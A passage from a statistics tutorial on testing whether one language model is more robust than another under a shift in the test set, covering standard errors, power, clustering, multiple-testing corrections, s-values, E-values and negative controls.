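A claim that B is more robust than A concerns the interaction between model and test set, which is the difference between the two drops. For each question $i$, let $D_i$ be B's score minus A's, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Then

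$$\text{drop}_A - \text{drop}_B = \bar{D}_Q - \bar{D}_P,$$

where $\bar{D}_P$ and $\bar{D}_Q$ are B's average lead on the original and shifted sets. A positive result favours B. On the original set, B leads by 11.4 points. On the shifted set as it stands, B trails by 3.6, so the raw interaction is −15 points. With the shifted set weighted to the original mix, B leads by 14.4, and the interaction is +3.

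Testing the two drops separately cannot establish the claim. After adjustment, A's 6-point drop has a standard error of 2.4 and B's 3-point drop has one of 1.5, so both are significant. With 900 questions in each set, A's drop would still be significant, but B's would fall just short of significance. A researcher might then report that the shift harmed only A, even though the evidence for a difference between the models would be slightly weaker than with the original sets.

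The interaction needs its own standard error, which combines the uncertainty in all four accuracies. For a target mix $m(z)$,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \sum_z m(z)^2\left[\frac{\text{Var}_P(D \mid z)}{n_P(z)} + \frac{\text{Var}_Q(D \mid z)}{n_Q(z)}\right],$$

where $n_P(z)$ and $n_Q(z)$ are the numbers of original and shifted questions in stratum $z$. If the two models' scores are independent, the variance of $D$ within a stratum is the sum of $a(1-a)$ for the two models' accuracies $a$ there. The results, in percentage points, are:

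| Comparison | A's drop minus B's | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −15 | 2.6 | −20.1 to −9.9 |
| Adjusted to the original mix | +3 | 2.8 | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| Adjusted to the shifted mix | +3 | 4.4 | −5.7 to 11.7 |

The misleading raw result is highly significant, but the corrected one is not. A standard error measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions, so it does not reflect confounding. Adding more questions with the same mixes would make the raw result even more significant.

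If the true advantage is 3 points, a test with 1,000 questions per set has only about a 19% chance of finding it significant. With 3.3 times as many questions, the chance rises only to 50%, because an estimate of exactly 3 points would just reach significance and about half of estimates would fall below that. For the usual target of 80%, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, the multiplier Zhang and Yang use for their own tests. Here that requires about 6.8 times the original number of questions. With 1,000 questions per set, the test reaches 80% power only if the true advantage is at least about 7.8 points.

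Adding easy shifted questions is more efficient than enlarging both sets equally. The 400 easy shifted questions contribute 69% of the variance because they carry 90% of the weight on the shifted side of the comparison. Adding 1,000 more would reduce the standard error to about 2.0 points, roughly as much as doubling both sets, which would take 2,000 more questions. The researcher would have to choose the new questions by their difficulty labels, not by the models' answers.

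The non-significant result doesn't establish that the models are equally robust either. To claim that, a researcher would set the largest difference they could ignore, say 2 points, and check that the 90% interval lies between −2 and 2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance for this purpose. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a large advantage for B.

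### Paired scores and related questions

Treating the models' scores as independent is usually wrong, because two models tend to fail on some of the same questions. The variance of $D$ is then smaller:

$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}(c_A) + \text{Var}(c_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c_A, c_B),$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two models' scores on a question. If the scores had a correlation of 0.3 among questions of the same difficulty, the standard error of the adjusted interaction would fall from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The sample needed for 80% power would fall from 6.8 to about 5 times the original. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired analysis generally, since it adds precision without new data. It does require each model's answer to every question, which published averages do not provide.

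Relations between questions usually work in the opposite direction. Five questions about one passage provide less information than five about separate passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. If clusters contain $m$ questions on average, the variance grows by the *design effect*,

$$1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC},$$

where the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the values of $D$ are within a cluster. With clusters of five and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The paired standard error of 2.4 points would then rise to 3.2, which more than cancels the gain from pairing.

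The design effect can differ greatly between pairs of models on the same benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated it for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions in 14 subjects. The median was 1.88, but it was 6.7 for one pair and 31.5 for another, because the models in those two pairs differed mainly in particular subjects. A design effect of 31.5 makes the standard error 5.6 times as large. With only 14 subjects as clusters, these estimates are uncertain.

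Repeated runs of the same question also form clusters. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, giving 468 pairs of results for each model. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 pairs held only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs. More runs would make the result for each task more precise but would add no new tasks.

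A *cluster bootstrap* can account for both pairing and clustering:

1. Draw whole clusters at random, with replacement, from each test set.
2. Keep both models' answers to every question in the clusters drawn.
3. Recalculate the accuracies within strata and the adjusted interaction.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples this way, drawing each question with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

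### Many strata and many models

The adjusted interaction is a single number, so one planned test of it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, however many strata it averages. Searching the strata for one where a model has an advantage does need a correction, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even when there are no real differences.

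*Holm's procedure* limits that chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest of $K$ with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/K$, and declares the $k$ smallest significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either procedure to every pair of models and, optionally, to every subset of a benchmark. Six models and four strata give 60 comparisons, so Holm's procedure would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0008.

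In the study of judges, Zhang and Yang applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 11 planned results. The three smallest p-values were 0.00004, 0.0004 and 0.045. The third would have been significant on its own, but the procedure set its limit at $0.05 \times 3/11 = 0.014$, so they called that result, a shift toward strictness in the judge Gemma, only suggestive.

The averages for Gemma also obscured a reversal between weak and stronger proposals. The new version was stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on weak proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on middling ones and 0.43 on strong ones. Across all proposals, the difference was only 0.11. A significance test of the average cannot detect this reversal, so a robustness study should report the difference in each stratum even if it tests only the average.

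The claim that B is more robust in *every* stratum requires a significant result in each one. No correction for multiple testing is needed, since one nonsignificant result is enough to defeat the claim. In the example, the interaction is 3 points in both strata, but its standard error is 3.0 for easy questions and 7.1 for hard ones. Both estimates favor B, but the data are far from supporting the claim.

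### How large a change in mix would alter the conclusion?

A researcher rarely knows the exact mix that users will bring, but can work out how far the mix would have to move to change the conclusion. In *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, Spini (2021) proposed reporting this distance alongside an estimate and its standard error. He developed the measure for policy experiments, where reweighting is often impossible because the new population's covariates are unavailable.

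With two strata, the nearest tie is easy to find. A is more accurate than B on the shifted questions, of which 60% are hard and 40% are easy. If the split were even, A and B would be equally accurate.

With more strata, many different mixes can produce a tie, and the researcher needs a measure of distance to find the nearest. Both Spini and Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

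$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,q) = \sum_z r(z)\ln\frac{r(z)}{q(z)},$$

where $q$ is the observed mix and $r$ is another one. Its unit is the *nat*, and it is zero when the mixes are identical. From 40% easy to 50% easy it is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

This distance is small enough that a user would need to sample about 100 questions to tell the two mixes apart at the usual significance level. The original set's mix is 0.55 nats from the shifted one, about 27 times as far.

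The s-value is $e^{-D_{\text{KL}}}$ for the nearest mix that produces a tie, so a value near 1 means that a tiny change would suffice. Here it is 0.98. If A's lead in stratum $z$ is $\tau(z)$, the s-value for a change in mix is

$$s = \min_\lambda \sum_z q(z)\,e^{\lambda\tau(z)},$$

and the nearest tying mix is proportional to $q(z)e^{\lambda\tau(z)}$ at the minimising $\lambda$. This makes the calculation easy even with hundreds of strata.

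Gupta and Rothenhäusler treat values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the threshold should depend on how much change one expects. To pass in this example, a result would have to hold when the share of easy questions rises from 40% to about 88%, which may be more than most users need. Comparing the distance with real differences between test sets is probably more informative than using a fixed threshold.

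The conclusion that B loses less to the shift is much more stable. B's drop is 3 points smaller in both strata, so no mix of the two can produce a tie, and the s-value is zero. Yet this conclusion is not statistically significant, so significance and stability need separate checks. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same fitted slope and p-value, to show that a significant result can also be unstable. Changing only the distribution of the horizontal variable could reduce the slope to zero in just one of the four, where the points follow a curve.

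Both distance measures assume that results within each stratum stay the same, so they do not apply to a user whose easy questions differ from those in the test.

### Covariates that nobody measured

Adjusting for difficulty leaves open the possibility that some other property explains the remaining 3 points. Suppose that the shifted set has more questions with tables, even among questions of the same difficulty, and that tables cost A more accuracy than B. The hidden composition effect is then roughly

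$$\text{change in the share with tables} \times (\text{A's loss from tables} - \text{B's loss from tables}).$$

A 10-point rise in that share combined with a 30-point difference in the losses would account for all of B's 3-point advantage, as would a 20-point rise with a 15-point difference. Difficulty changed by 50 points and its effect on the models differed by 36 points, which moved the comparison by 18 points. An unmeasured covariate with a sixth of that effect would erase B's advantage.

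Two general methods from medical and social research address similar questions. The first, *Rosenbaum bounds*, applies to matched examples. The researcher assumes that a hidden covariate could make one matched example's odds of belonging to the shifted set up to $\Gamma$ times the other's, then raises $\Gamma$ from 1 (no hidden bias) until the worst possible p-value exceeds 0.05. For a robustness comparison, the outcome would be $D$, B's score minus A's. In the example, the adjusted difference is not significant even at $\Gamma = 1$, so this method has no significant result to test.

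The *E-value* is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden covariate would need with both the test set and the outcome to explain an observed risk ratio. For a risk ratio $R$ above 1,

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

B's error rate on easy questions rises from 5% to 8%, a risk ratio of 1.6, so its E-value is about 2.6. A's error rate rises from 20% to 26%, which gives an E-value of 1.9. These values concern whether the shift harmed each model at all, not whether it harmed one more than the other, so a researcher could report two large E-values without any support for a claim about the ranking.

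Such calculations show how strong a hidden covariate would have to be, but not whether one exists. A *negative control*, a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, can provide evidence about that, because any difference beyond chance reveals a problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no drift. Kaplan's earlier method, which it adapts, also used positive controls, comparisons with a known effect to detect.

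To test the comparison of A and B, the researcher could draw a fake "shifted" set from spare original questions, 60% of them hard, and run the whole analysis on it. The adjusted interaction should be close to zero. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* recommends synthetic controls as a supplement to balance tables, but these controls test only the adjustment for measured covariates. To look for unmeasured covariates, the researcher could ask the people who wrote the shifted questions to write more without the shift. If A and B still differed on these after adjustment for difficulty, the likely cause would be something about the new writers' questions.

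A *placebo* serves the same purpose when the researcher changes the examples directly. To test whether old and new judges disagreed because they had different information, Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same packet of facts about each proposal. For comparison, they also supplied packets of irrelevant facts in the same format. Across 128 proposals, the irrelevant packets moved the gap between old and new judges toward zero by 0.17 standard deviations for one family of judges and 0.11 for the other, and only the first change was significant. The real facts narrowed the gap by 0.09 less than the irrelevant ones, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.01. The facts had no detectable benefit, and the packets' small effect seems to have come from their format.

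A robustness study can copy this design. If a language model rewrites the questions in a dialect to create the shift, the same model can rewrite them in standard English as a placebo. If B's advantage also appears on the placebo questions, it probably comes from the rewriting rather than the dialect.

### What to report

On these data, the researcher could report that A lost much less accuracy than B between the two test sets before adjustment for difficulty. After adjustment, the estimate favours B, but it is too uncertain to support a ranking. The following table lists the claims that other results would support, assuming that the standard errors account for clustering and that any negative control or placebo shows no difference.

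| Result | Report with it | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly smaller raw drop | Both mixes and the SMD for each covariate | The model lost less accuracy between these two test sets |
| Significantly smaller standardised drop | Target mix, reasons for the covariates, effective sample size, strength of hidden covariate needed to erase the result | The model is more robust at that mix, given the covariates adjusted for |
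| Significantly smaller drop in every stratum | Drops and number of examples in each stratum | The model is more robust at any mix of these strata |
| No significant difference in standardised drops | Interval and smallest detectable difference | Neither model has a demonstrated advantage |
| 90% interval within limits set in advance | The limits and the reason for them | The models are about equally robust at that mix |
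| Significantly higher shifted accuracy at a stated mix | The mix at which the models tie, and its distance | The model is the more accurate choice for that mix |
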